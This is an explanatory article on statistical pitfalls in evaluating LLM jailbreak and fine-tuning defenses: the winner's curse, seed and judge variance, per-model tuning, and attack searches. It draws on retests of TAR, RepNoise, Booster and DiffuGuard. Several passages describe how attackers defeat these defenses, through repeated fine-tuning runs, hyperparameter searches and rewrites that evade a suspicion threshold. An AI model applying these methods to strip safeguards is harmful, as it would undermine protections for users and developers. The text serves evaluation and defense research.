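Most of the gain comes from the first few settings, and it would take about 60 settings to double the gain from five. Quadrupling the number of prompts halves the gain, but this is expensive, and benchmark designers tend to stop adding prompts sooner. *GuidedBench* (2025), a jailbreak benchmark, uses 200 prompts because uncertainty fell sharply up to about 100 and slowly after that. The 95% confidence interval for a method's ASR was 6.21 points wide on average. According to the paper, this is narrow enough because methods typically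 differ by more than 10 points. But at a true ASR of 20%, the formula for $\sigma$ gives an interval about 11 points wide on 200 prompts, even for a single setting fixed in advance.

### Where the formula breaks down

Real settings are seldom equally good. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006), a paper about business decisions, gives an example with three options whose true values are evenly spaced, and the inflation shrinks as the spacing grows. If the spacing is zero, the winner looks 0.85 standard errors better than it is. The figure falls to 0.54 at a spacing of one standard error, 0.21 at two and 0.07 at three. The 0.54 comes from *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007), which replaced the original paper's figure of 0.22.

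For a filter tested on 100 prompts, the standard error is about 4 points. If a team compared three settings with true rates of 16%, 20% and 24%, the winner would still look about 2 points better than it is, and the team would pick the truly best setting only 73% of the time. The inflation nearly disappears when one setting is far better than the rest.

The number of settings tried can also be a poor guide to how much a score could improve by chance. A filter with its threshold at 0.50 and the same filter at 0.51 block nearly the same requests, so their errors are almost identical and $r$ is close to 1. Sweeping a threshold through a hundred values therefore gives far fewer than a hundred independent chances. But $k$ should include every version whose result could have ended up in the paper, including other templates and judges tried along the way, and teams rarely keep count of those.

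The normal approximation fails near 0%, which is where defense developers most want the ASR to be. If the true ASR is 1% at each of ten settings, again with 100 prompts, the formula gives an expected lowest ASR of about −0.5%, which is impossible. The exact probability that one setting shows no successful attacks is $0.99^{100}$, or 37%. If the errors are independent, there is a 99% chance that at least one of the ten settings shows none. Even with a true ASR of 3%, the team has a 39% chance of getting a 0% result it can report.

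Ordinary error bars don't help with that zero, because plugging 0% into the formula for $\sigma$ gives a standard error of zero. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of jailbreak defenses, and *The Great Pretender* (2026), a study of randomness in jailbreaks, both use the Wilson interval instead. For an observed rate $\hat p$ it runs between

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

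with $z=1.96$ for 95% confidence. For zero successes in 100 attempts, the interval runs from 0% to 3.7%. It applies to a single test, though, and makes no allowance for nine others that came out worse. It also depends on counting $n$ honestly. *The Great Pretender* counts 1,000 prompts with five random seeds each as 5,000 observations. Five tries at one prompt carry less information than five different prompts, so the intervals are probably too narrow.

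### How much do safety tests vary?

Models can answer the same prompt differently on different runs, so equally good settings can get different scores by chance even when tested on the same prompts. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, varying the random seed and the temperature (which controls how randomly a model picks its words). Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got different labels (refusal, partial answer or full compliance) on different runs. For Llama 3.1 8B at a temperature of 1.0, a single response matched the verdict from many samples 90.3% of the time. Larsen used requests without jailbreaks, and the least stable ones were mostly about copyright, so the figures may not carry over to attacks on dangerous topics.

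Some of this noise comes from the judge. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that model judges at a temperature of 1.0 changed an average of 13.6% of their verdicts when run again. The paper treats this as 13.6 wrong outcomes per 100 questions, enough to reverse the ranking of two models up to 10 points apart. The effect on the score is smaller than that, because changes in opposite directions cancel. If each change is equally likely to go either way, a score on 100 questions typically moves by about 4 points.

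Rerunning the whole test gives a more direct measure. In *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026), a safe model's safety score from one run typically differed from its score over ten runs by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. With nine runs, the difference fell to 0.9 points, partly because those nine were among the ten.

Training adds another kind of noise, which testing on more prompts doesn't reduce. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned small models on ordinary instructions, five times each, changing only the random seed. They then gave each copy 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, one copy complied with 73% of them and another with 82%. A team that trained its own defense and a competing one only once each could get a nine-point lead from the random seed alone.

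The seed of the original model matters as well. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) built 150 one-billion-parameter models from 25 training datasets and measured how often each model failed to refuse a jailbreak. Training data explained 49% of the variation between models, differences between pretraining runs on the same data explained 32%, and the seed of the later safety training explained 19%. The intervals are wide (11% to 37% for the safety training seed), and much larger models may behave differently.

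Their study also applies to picking the best attack. They compared 91 jailbreak templates and found that the most effective one on a given model was still the most effective in 67% of cases after a new round of safety training, but in only 27% after a new pretraining run on the same data.

Some recent defense papers report this kind of noise. *DACE* (2026), which trains a model against an attacker that improves alongside it, repeats the training with three random seeds for both its own method and a rival, MAGIC. DACE's lead over MAGIC on the main safety measures is 10 to 100 times the spread between seeds, so luck with seeds does not plausibly explain it. The paper treats the differences in compliance with harmless requests and in instruction-following as noise. However, it repeats the training on only one of its three models, and most of its tables come from single runs.

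*Antares-Smaug* (2026) trained one of its models a second time with a new seed, and the average success rate of text-injection attacks was 29.5% instead of 31.2%. Adding injection examples to the training data reduced the average to 2.7%. That version was trained with only one seed, but a drop of more than 28 points is convincing without a second, while a rival's claim of a two-point improvement would need one.

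### What a longer search buys

Researchers in ordinary machine learning worked on these problems earlier, with models that are now mostly of historical interest. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, asked how the best score depends on the number of settings a team tries. Suppose a team tries $n$ random settings, and let $V$ be the score of one of them. The best score is at most $v$ only if every score is, so

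$$P(\text{best of }n\le v)=P(V\le v)^n$$

A team that has already tried $B$ settings can use their scores to estimate $P(V\le v)$, the probability that a randomly chosen setting scores at most $v$. It can then plot the expected best score for every smaller number of settings without running more experiments.

One comparison tested two programs that judge the sentiment of movie reviews. Logistic regression, a simple and older method, had the higher expected score when the search covered fewer than about ten settings, but a neural network scored higher with a longer search. An honest researcher could have reached either conclusion, depending on when the computing budget ran out.

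In a random sample of 50 papers from a 2018 language-processing conference, 74% reported at least some of the best settings, but only 10% reported the number of settings tried and 8% the range searched. Without the number tried, a reader can't estimate $m_k$.

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) found in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that the method's estimate is too low on average, because the formula allows the same setting to be drawn twice. If a team tries two settings and scores 30 and 40, the best of two is 40, but the formula gives 37.5. Averaging over sets of distinct trials fixes this. They also showed that a common way of putting error bars on the expected best score is unreliable. Once the search reached 20 settings, the 95% intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time.

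The best score improves with search effort both because longer searches find better settings and because they find luckier measurements. For a defense, the real improvement is the part that remains when the chosen settings are tested on new prompts.

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured the sources of noise in five tasks, including image recognition and text classification. They retrained models 200 times for each source of randomness. The choice of data caused the most variation. The network's starting values generally caused less than half as much, and the search for good settings added about as much as the starting values. The total variation was about as large as the typical published improvement.

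They then simulated researchers comparing two methods with a single run each. These researchers declared a winner about 10% of the time when there was no real difference, and missed about 75% of the differences worth finding. Averaging more runs helps less when they all use settings from the same search, because that search's luck affects every run and makes their results correlated. The same correlation also reduces the winner's curse. In the task where averaging worked best, averaging runs that differed only in their starting values never did better than about two fully independent repetitions.

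The choice of which settings to search can also change the result of a comparison. Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, repeated a well-known comparison of training algorithms. They searched over the learning rate, left the other settings of an algorithm called Adam at their defaults, and found that Adam did worse than simpler methods. When they also searched over one of those other settings, Adam did just as well. Error bars did not reveal the problem, because both results were statistically sound for the range searched. Cooper and colleagues call this "hyperparameter deception". Unlike the winner's curse, it would persist with an infinite test set. A rival defense left at its default settings can lose for the same reason. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), a thesis with a chapter on the subject, recommends that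 researchers explain how they chose the range to search.

### Held-out prompts, and what they miss

The usual way to avoid the winner's curse is to pick the setting on one group of prompts and report the ASR on a held-out group. The luck that made the setting win doesn't carry over to the new prompts, so the expected ASR goes back to 20%. However, splitting 100 prompts in half makes the final figure less precise, raising its standard error from 4 points to 5.7. The smaller selection set also gives noisier scores, which lead to worse choices. Cawley and Talbot (2010) argue in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* that low variance in the score used for choosing matters at least as much as lack of bias.

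Chang and colleagues looked for the prompts that broke each model most often. They had 20 responses to each prompt, so they used half to choose the worst prompts and the other half to measure how often those prompts broke the model. This keeps chance variation between responses from inflating the measured failure rate, but it doesn't test whether the result holds for other prompts.

Hu and Tang scored the first and last versions of their self-improving models' instructions on 64 unused questions. On average, this removed the bias in the reported gain, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

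Held-out prompts give an unbiased score only if nobody uses the result to change the defense. Suppose the team gets 22% on them, adjusts the filter, checks again, and stops when the figure looks good. After ten rounds, it has picked the best of ten results on those prompts, so the score is biased again. Public benchmarks have the same problem on a larger scale, because later teams build on the designs that did well on them. Repeating the choice for each model, or counting wins across a table, creates more opportunities for chance to improve the reported results.

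In a preregistered study, Hu and Tang measured the effect of reusing the same questions. Their models proposed four rewrites at a time and kept the best one if it beat the current version, scoring every round on the same set. With 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points above the accuracy on held-out questions, and with 256 it was 1 to 5 points above. On 16 questions, the scores of two published tools for improving prompts, GEPA and MIPROv2, were also too high, by 26 and 7 points.

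Once a version had won a round partly by luck, later versions had to beat its inflated score, so the gains reported after that were less exaggerated than the formula for fresh questions would suggest. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. It could also affect a defense team. If the current threshold has a true ASR of 20% but scored 13% by luck, a new one with a true ASR of 17% will usually look worse and be discarded, even though it is 3 percentage points better.

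Testing on held-out prompts also won't reveal that a defense has overfitted to known attacks. If a filter learns to recognize the phrasing of one published jailbreak collection, it will block new prompts from that collection just as well. Its low ASR is accurate for that collection but doesn't measure how well it blocks other attacks. Holding out whole types of attack is a better check, but it covers only the types people have already thought of. In the 2025 retest, for example, PIGuard stopped every static attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro but failed against most of the search attacks.

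## What changes when a defense is tuned separately for each model?

Tuning a defense separately for each model can make it fit each one better, but it also makes it easier to pick settings that scored well by luck. If a team tries ten equally good settings on five models and picks the best-scoring setting for each model, the average attack success rate (ASR) will look about 6.2 points lower than it really is. If it picks the best-scoring single setting for all five, the average will look only about 2.8 points lower.

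In the invented filter example, the team left Model C out of its table because the filter worked badly on that model. The team could instead have kept Model C and lowered the threshold for it alone. That might have been good engineering or another selection effect, depending on how the team chose the new threshold.

### The settings a defense exposes

A filter has at least a threshold to tune. A defense that acts inside the network also requires choosing which layers (the successive stages of the computation) to act on and how strongly. T-Vaccine, for example, disturbs a model's internal representations during safety training, in layers that its developers consider relevant to safety. Someone has to choose those layers and the size of the disturbance.

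Training defenses have the most settings. A loss weight determines how much the safety objective counts relative to the ordinary training objective. Developers also choose how fast the model learns, how many examples it sees and when to stop. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for testing whether open-weight models stay safe after somebody modifies them, lists 12 adjustable settings for a defense called Booster, including a loss weight that can range from 1 to 20.

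### Five models, ten settings

Suppose the true ASR is 20% for every setting on every model, and the team tests each combination on 100 prompts. By the winner's curse formula, choosing the best-scoring setting for a single model lowers its measured ASR by an expected $m_k\sigma = 1.54\times 4$, or 6.2 points. If the team chooses separately for each model, every model gets the same expected reduction, so the average measured ASR also falls by an expected 6.2 points.

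A team that must use one setting everywhere compares ten averages instead. If the errors are independent, averaging over $M$ models divides the standard error by $\sqrt{M}$, so the expected gains are

$$G_{\text{separate}}=m_k\,\sigma,\qquad G_{\text{shared}}=\frac{m_k\,\sigma}{\sqrt{M}}$$

With five models, the team would report an average ASR of about 13.8% after separate tuning and 17.2% with a shared setting. The gain from separate tuning is $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.2, times the gain from a shared setting. With 20 models, the gain from a shared setting falls to 1.4 points, while the gain from separate tuning stays at 6.2. Testing on more models therefore doesn't reduce the average gain from luck if every model gets its own setting, although a longer results table looks more convincing.

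The errors may not be independent across models. A filter that reads only the user's request blocks the same prompts whichever model sits behind it, so a threshold that gets lucky on one model will tend to get lucky on the others. If the errors of one setting on any two models have a correlation of $c$, the shared gain becomes

$$G_{\text{shared}}=m_k\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+(M-1)c}{M}}$$

For $c=0.5$ and five models, the gain from a shared setting is 4.8 points, and for $c=1$ it equals the gain from tuning each model separately. A shared setting helps most when the models fail on different prompts.

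The luck matters more when a team compares its defense with a rival. Suppose the rival is equally good but the team runs it only at its default setting. The tuned defense will then lead by 6.2 points on average. In a standard significance test on the 500 results for each defense, that lead would be about two and a half standard errors, which most readers would accept as real. If the team tried five settings per model for the rival, the expected lead would shrink to 1.5 points. With ten, it would disappear and the comparison would be fair, although both ASRs would still be too low.

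### Weight decay and early stopping

Research on image classifiers includes a well-documented case of unequal tuning. Adversarial training, the main defense to survive the 2018 retest, attracted many proposed improvements. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that stopping training early gave most of the same benefit. After a certain point in adversarial training, the network keeps getting better at resisting attacks on its training images but gets worse at resisting them on new images. In one test on CIFAR-10, using a copy of the network saved before that point cut the error rate under attack from 31.1% to 28.4%. With early stopping, the original method matched the best published ones.

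One of the methods it matched was TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that had won a competition. But TRADES's own code already used early stopping, so early stopping could not explain why it had lost its lead. To look for the reason, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) examined the settings of 21 published methods in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*. Training lasted from 30 to 300 passes through the data, and the number of images per training step ranged from 32 to 256. Only two of the methods used early stopping.

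The setting that mattered most was weight decay, which pulls a network's parameters toward zero during training. The 21 papers used three values, 0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.0005, and few readers would have paid attention to the difference. Pang and colleagues trained the same network at each value and attacked it with a standard ten-step attack. Under attack, the network classified 49.45% of images correctly at the lowest value and 56.60% at the highest. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so the standard error is about half a percentage point, and random variation in the test images cannot explain a seven-point gap. Many papers had claimed smaller improvements than this for a new method.

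Accuracy on ordinary images barely changed (85.87% and 86.07%), so a check on utility would not have exposed the problem.

Three research teams had by then compared TRADES with the original method, often called PGD-AT, and reached conflicting conclusions. In slides about the paper, Pang and colleagues attribute the conflict to different weight decay settings. Zhang and colleagues, who invented TRADES, used 0.0002 for both methods. Rice and colleagues used 0.0005 for PGD-AT but kept 0.0002 for TRADES. Gowal and colleagues used 0.0005 for both. The paper's measurements, all on one type of network, reproduce the three results. The accuracies are measured against AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

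| Comparison | Weight decay, TRADES | Weight decay, PGD-AT | Accuracy, TRADES | Accuracy, PGD-AT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 50.94% | 48.72% |
| Rice and colleagues | 0.0002 | 0.0005 | 50.94% | 52.19% |
| Gowal and colleagues | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 53.83% | 52.19% |

The conclusion in the slides that nobody was wrong is generous. Each team reported what it measured, but TRADES did better in both comparisons with equal weight decay, and PGD-AT did better only in the one with unequal weight decay.

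The best value for one setting can also depend on another. When Pang and colleagues quadrupled the number of images per training step and changed nothing else, accuracy under the ten-step attack fell from 56.60% to 50.17%. Raising the learning rate in proportion brought it back to 55.49%. A team that adjusts one setting at a time could wrongly conclude that using more images per step makes a network less robust.

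Pang and colleagues responded by treating early stopping as a default and choosing the stopping point on held-out validation images. They also published a recommended baseline for CIFAR-10, including a weight decay of 0.0005, and advised researchers either to tune on validation data or to use well-established settings. Retraining TRADES with better settings raised its accuracy under AutoAttack by roughly 2 to 4 points, depending on the network and the other settings. This was enough to beat the AutoAttack leaderboard's previous best models trained without additional data, so the old settings had made TRADES look worse than it was. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that their recommended values may not suit other datasets.

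Research on training language models has run into the same problem. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and Ma, 2025) compared optimizers, the algorithms that update a model's parameters during training. Papers had claimed that new optimizers were 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the usual choice. Against a well-tuned AdamW, the best were about 1.4 times as fast on models with 0.1 billion parameters and only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Model size therefore explains part of the shortfall, but Wen and colleagues also blame unequal tuning. They consider it unfair to copy one optimizer's settings to another because the best values differ. Using identical settings for two defenses can be unfair for the same reason. Weight decay means the same thing in TRADES and PGD-AT, but a loss weight of 5 in one defense has no counterpart in another.

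### Searching for settings on both sides

Hossain and colleagues let the attacker search systematically. They tested nine attacks on 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Five of the models were versions of one Llama model to which other researchers had added defenses. Six of the attacks fine-tune the model on harmful data in different ways, and two fine-tune it on harmless data to imitate a developer who weakens the safeguards by accident. The ninth changes the model's internal representation of the prompt instead of its parameters.

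For each model, an automated search tried 40 configurations of every attack except the ninth, varying values such as the learning rate and the length of training. The ninth attack used settings from earlier work because each run took seven to eight times as much compute. A judge model scored replies to harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1, giving higher scores to specific and convincing compliance. The search kept the highest-scoring configuration that did not lower the model's result on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by more than 10% of its original value.

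The limit excludes attacks that badly damage the model. With no limit, the configuration that made Qwen3-8B look most harmful under one attack also cut its MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59% to 18%, and a model that damaged is probably little use to a criminal. The limit is imprecise, though, because Hossain and colleagues measured accuracy on 560 questions. A single score near 45% therefore has a standard error of about 2 points, compared with a permitted drop of 4.5 points.

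All 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. Smaller searches on two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, produced scores of 0.86 or more. The winner's curse also inflates the attacker's scores, because each is the best of up to 40 measurements. But an attacker would keep the best configuration in practice too, and an inflation of a few hundredths does not change the conclusion.

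Of the five defended versions, only TAR lowered the worst score noticeably, by 0.12. TAR trains a model against a simulated attacker who fine-tunes it. TAR also cut the model's MMLU-Pro accuracy from about 45% to 18% before any attack. About 8 points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format.

Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defenses to three base models themselves, mostly using the settings from the original papers. Most of the defenses did very little. Four of them (Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD) left the average score under malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended model's on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Hossain and colleagues changed the published settings twice, both times to help the defense. They trained CTRL for 5 passes instead of 50, because 50 made the model forget much of what it knew, and they raised SDD's learning rate fortyfold because the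 published value had little effect.

The published settings may also have been wrong for these models. In a check on the older Llama-2-7B, the team's copy of Booster cut the harmfulness score after an attack from 0.18 to 0.03, so the code worked. To find out how much the settings mattered, Hossain and colleagues tuned Booster and TAR-V, a variant of TAR, separately for each of the three base models. They proceeded as follows:

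1. They weakened one of the fine-tuning attacks by allowing at most 64 training steps and making only 2% of the data harmful. A 40-trial search found its best configuration against the undefended model.
2. They held that attack fixed and searched over the defense's settings in 30 trials, keeping the version with the lowest harmfulness score.
3. They searched again for the best weak attack and the best strong attack on the tuned model.

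Against the weak attack, the tuned Booster cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the Llama-3-8B base model. The tuned TAR-V cut it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. These are the three of six defense-model combinations singled out in the paper's text. Tuning also reduced the damage to MMLU-Pro scores in five of the six combinations. Against the strong attack, the harmfulness score ended at 0.82 or higher for every version of both defenses.

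Chance did not produce the result on Qwen, because on a few hundred prompts the best of 30 equally good settings would gain at most about 0.06 from the luck of the prompts. Without the third step, the 0.07 might have described only the one attack configuration that Booster had been tuned to stop. The result has not been tested on other harmful requests or on a second training run.

Default settings had therefore greatly understated Booster's performance on one model, and a paper that used it there as an untuned baseline could easily have claimed to beat it. But even after tuning, both defenses failed against an attacker who can use more harmful data and train for longer. Attackers can usually do both on open-weight models, so the failure against this stronger attack is the more important result. The weak attack is closer to what a company faces when it offers fine-tuning as a service and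 screens the data customers upload.

### When separate settings are fair

Companies that run chatbots tune defenses for their own model. *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2025), a small proof of concept, argues that product teams should tune the prompts and filters around a model as they tune any other setting. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) advises them to test each defense on the model they will use, because a defense that paraphrases the user's request gave very different results on different models. That evidence is weak because it comes from two models with 20 prompts each, and at an ASR near 50%, 20 prompts give a standard error of 11 percentage points. But the TamperBench results for Booster also suggest that a defense's effect varies between models.

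Requiring one shared setting can also hide real protection. Suppose each of five models has a different best setting, which lowers its true ASR to 10%, and every other setting leaves it at 20%. Separate tuning could bring the average down to 10%. The best shared setting helps only one of the five models, so its average is 18%. A company that uses one of these models could tune the defense for that model and reach 10%, so the 18% would badly understate the protection available to it.

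Separate tuning allows a fair test if the team fixes the rule for choosing settings in advance. For example, the filter team could decide to use the lowest threshold that blocks no more than 2% of harmless requests. The thresholds would differ between models, but nobody could adjust one after seeing a disappointing ASR. The experiment would then test the rule, and a company with a different model could apply the same rule and expect similar protection.

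The rule may use only data that a company would have before an attack, such as known jailbreaks, ordinary traffic and attacks the company has built itself. It may not use the prompts used for the reported ASR. In the TamperBench search, the defender tuned against one weak attack and then faced new searches, which is close to what happens in practice. A team that picks each model's threshold from the final test results uses information that no company would have in advance.

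The rival defenses must get equal effort as well. Equal effort can mean the same number of trials, the same computing time or the same amount of data, and these can favor different methods. A filter threshold takes seconds to change, while each trial of a training defense means training a model. Giving each defense thirty trials would strongly favor the training defense if the comparison is supposed to reflect what a company can afford. Readers can judge whether the comparison is fair if the paper reports the number of trials and their cost.

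When a team has no budget to tune a rival defense, it is still reasonable to use the published settings. They are easy to check, and using them keeps the team from quietly choosing bad values for the rival. But the comparison then shows only that the new defense, tuned for these models, beat the old one with settings published for other models.

### Telling a good fit from luck

The most direct check is to report results for one shared setting next to results for separate settings. In the example with no real differences, luck alone puts the two results 3.4 points apart. If the gap is 15 points, the models probably need different settings, but a gap of 3 points is more simply explained by luck, so the shared figure is the safer estimate.

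In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) searched for their method's three main settings on one model, Qwen-3.5-4B, and one task, then used the same values for three models and three tasks. The method protects a model from harmful examples in a customer's data by adjusting each step of fine-tuning so that few safety examples get much worse. The settings control how much worse an example may get, what share of the examples may exceed that limit, and how sharply the method reacts near it.

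They also published the results of their search over nine configurations. The share of 700 harmful requests that drew a harmful reply ranged from 30.0% to 35.0%. Each share has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so nine equally good configurations would typically span about 5 points, and the whole range could be noise. The configuration they chose scored 32.0%, which was not the lowest. In this case, tuning could have done little to improve the defense or to make it look better by chance.

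The search used only one model, so the other two serve as held-out models. The table shows the share of harmful replies before and after fine-tuning on labeling movie reviews, when half the training data was harmful.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After, no defense | After, with the defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B (used in the search) | 35.0% | 54.6% | 34.0% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 54.6% | 67.0% | 53.9% |
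| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.6% | 91.0% | 77.6% |

The defense kept harmful replies at about their earlier level on all three models and did the same on the other two tasks. If the settings had suited only Qwen-3.5-4B, the other two models' results would probably be worse.

The comparison with rival defenses is less certain. Entesari and Fazlyab ran the rivals at the settings in their original papers wherever those applied. With Booster, 66.5% of Qwen-3.5-4B's replies ended up harmful, a higher rate than with no defense. Booster's published settings may not suit that model, as they did not suit Qwen3-8B in TamperBench. But half the data was harmful here, compared with 2% in the test where tuning helped Booster so much, so tuning might not have helped.

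Testing on a held-out model can be too strict when a setting has no common scale across models. For example, a threshold on one model's internal activity may be meaningless on another. A fairer test keeps the rule for choosing the setting and uses it to choose a new value for the new model. With five models, a team can develop the rule on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each model has been held out once.

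*DiffuGuard* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2025) provides the data for several sensitivity curves, which show how a result changes as one setting changes. The defense is for diffusion language models, which start from a fully masked reply and fill in many words at each step. It adds randomness to the early steps, because a model that always keeps its most confident words tends to lock in a harmful answer. It then checks the first block of text and regenerates part of it if the model's internal state looks suspicious.

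A table in the paper lists the defense's four settings for each of four models. Three are the same for every model, but the starting amount of randomness is 0.7 for a model called Dream and 0.3 for the rest. Another table suggests that this separate setting contributed almost nothing to the drop in ASR on Dream. One attack's ASR was 99.23% on the undefended model, 32.88% with the randomness set to 0.3, and 31.54% with it set to 0.9. Raising the randomness from 0.3 to 0.9 also lowered Dream's accuracy on grade-school math from 76.35% to 72.10%.

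The shared settings matter far more. On the model LLaDA, raising the threshold for a suspicious internal state from 0.1 to 0.3 increased the ASR of another attack from 51.92% to 96.15%, which is almost no protection. Raising the share of words to regenerate from 90%, the main setting, to 95% roughly halved the ASR on LLaDA, from 51.92% to 26.54%, so Li and colleagues did not pick the value with the lowest ASR. The table gives no utility figures for these two settings, so it does not show whether stricter values would make the model less useful.

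Lowering a filter's threshold can only block more requests, so its ASR curve falls smoothly even if the filter can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Judging the filter also requires a curve showing how many harmless requests it blocks.

The curve also applies only to the attacks used to produce it. In a further test by Li and colleagues, another model rewrote each attack to keep the internal state below the suspicion threshold. Against DiffuGuard combined with a safety reminder in the prompt, the attack success rate rose from 24.42% to 65.58% on LLaDA and from 37.31% to 84.62% on Dream.

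## How does a poorly tuned attack make a defense look strong?

An attack with badly chosen settings can fail where a slightly different version would succeed. If a paper tests only the version that fails, the defense looks strong. In one case, researchers reran published attacks on two defenses five times each, changing little besides the order of the attacker's training data. The published results fell within the range they observed, but the most successful runs removed nearly all of the protection.

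### Why an attacker may keep the best result

A defense team that tries ten settings and reports the best score will usually report too good a score. An attacker who tries ten settings and uses the best one is just attacking well. The developer moves first and has to release the model with one version of the defense, $d$. The attacker moves second and can try every attack $a$ in the set $\mathcal{A}$ that the threat model allows. The attack success rate (ASR) that matters for security is therefore

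$$V(d)=\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\ \mathrm{ASR}(d,a)$$

Apart from sampling noise, a paper that tests a single attack can only understate $V(d)$. A team that searches less for attacks therefore makes its defense look better, whether it limited the search strategically or just ran short of time.

Trying the attack on the undefended model first doesn't solve this. The settings that work best there may fail on the defended model, which may need different ones. The results table would then show a high ASR without the defense and a low one with it, even if a small adjustment would have made the attack work equally well on the defended model.

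The winner's curse also applies to attackers, but only to some of their luck. If the winning attack happened to face easy test prompts, its ASR will drop on new ones. But luck in producing the attack lasts, because someone who fine-tunes a model five times and gets one copy that answers dangerous questions can keep using that copy. Suppose each run has a 40% chance of success. Researchers who try the attack once have a 60% chance of reporting that the defense held, while an attacker who tries it five times has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

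Researchers usually can't test every configuration of an attack. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls exhaustive testing of such attacks computationally prohibitive, since even a standard fine-tuning attack can vary in its learning rate, length, algorithm and data. Five settings with four values each make 1,024 combinations, before any repeats. The 40-trial searches in TamperBench are a compromise, and many defense papers run far fewer trials.

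### Two defenses against fine-tuning

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) retested RepNoise and TAR, two defenses meant to survive an attacker who fine-tunes the model. These two were chosen because both papers gave a clearly defined threat model and a criterion for failure, so the retest didn't single out careless work. Nicholas Carlini, who worked on the retests described earlier, also co-authored this paper.

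RepNoise trains a model so that its internal representations of harmful questions and answers look like random noise, which is meant to leave an attacker nothing useful to recover. Rosati and colleagues, who developed RepNoise, applied it to Llama-2-7B-Chat and reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after an attacker had fine-tuned it on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

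TAR, one of the defenses in the TamperBench tests, comes from Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Its main use is to keep a model from helping with weapons. The team first scrambles the model's representations of the dangerous subject, then repeatedly simulates short fine-tuning attacks and adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to minimize

$$\lambda_{\mathrm{TR}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\mathrm{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big]+\lambda_{\mathrm{retain}}\,L_{\mathrm{retain}}(\theta)$$

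The first term is large if the model is useful to the attacker after a simulated attack. The second is large if the model has lost its ordinary abilities. The two $\lambda$ values are loss weights. Each simulated attack lasts 64 steps, where a step is one update of the parameters on a small batch of examples.

The test for TAR is WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on expert knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. Tamirisa and colleagues applied TAR to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which gets about 70% on the biology questions without the defense and close to 25% with it. In the first version of their paper, they claimed that TAR resisted up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning.

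### Five runs instead of one

The original RepNoise code kept the attacker's training examples in a fixed order and always chose the model's most likely next word, so repeating the attack gave the same result every time. A researcher could easily mistake this for stability. Qi and colleagues used the same code, data, settings and defended model, but shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates they tested, the most harmful of the five runs scored almost as high as the same attack on the undefended model.

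For TAR, they repeated three of the original attacks, each 1,000 steps long. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these failed completely and that the third raised the biology score to about 45%. All three published figures were within the range of the five new runs, but the best run of each attack scored above 60%, not far below the undefended model's score.

The fine-tuned copies differed by more than luck with the test questions can explain. The biology part of WMDP has 1,273 questions, so a score near 60% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and picking the best of five equally good copies would add less than 2 points. An attacker could find the best copy by running the same public test.

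Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed the variation at 1,000 steps and found a cause for the earlier, steadier results. A software tool had been replacing the random seeds they set with a default one, so they had tested the defense only on data orders they had already used to train it. Nobody could have spotted this from reading the paper. They also report that TAR consistently withstands 500 steps across different orders, and the final paper claims resistance to "hundreds of steps".

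### The trainer, the schedule and the prompt

Qi and colleagues then replaced the original teams' custom training code with a widely used standard trainer. The attack on RepNoise became more consistent and left the defended model as vulnerable as the undefended one. The attacks on TAR also generally became more stable and more successful.

Faults in the RepNoise attack code may be part of the reason. The code trained the model to predict everything in each example, including the filler that pads short texts to a standard length, which probably wasted some of the training. Qi and colleagues also found that 75.3% of the items in RepNoise's test set appeared in both the data used to train the defense and the data used to attack it. They kept this overlap in their main comparison so that their results would be comparable with the original ones.

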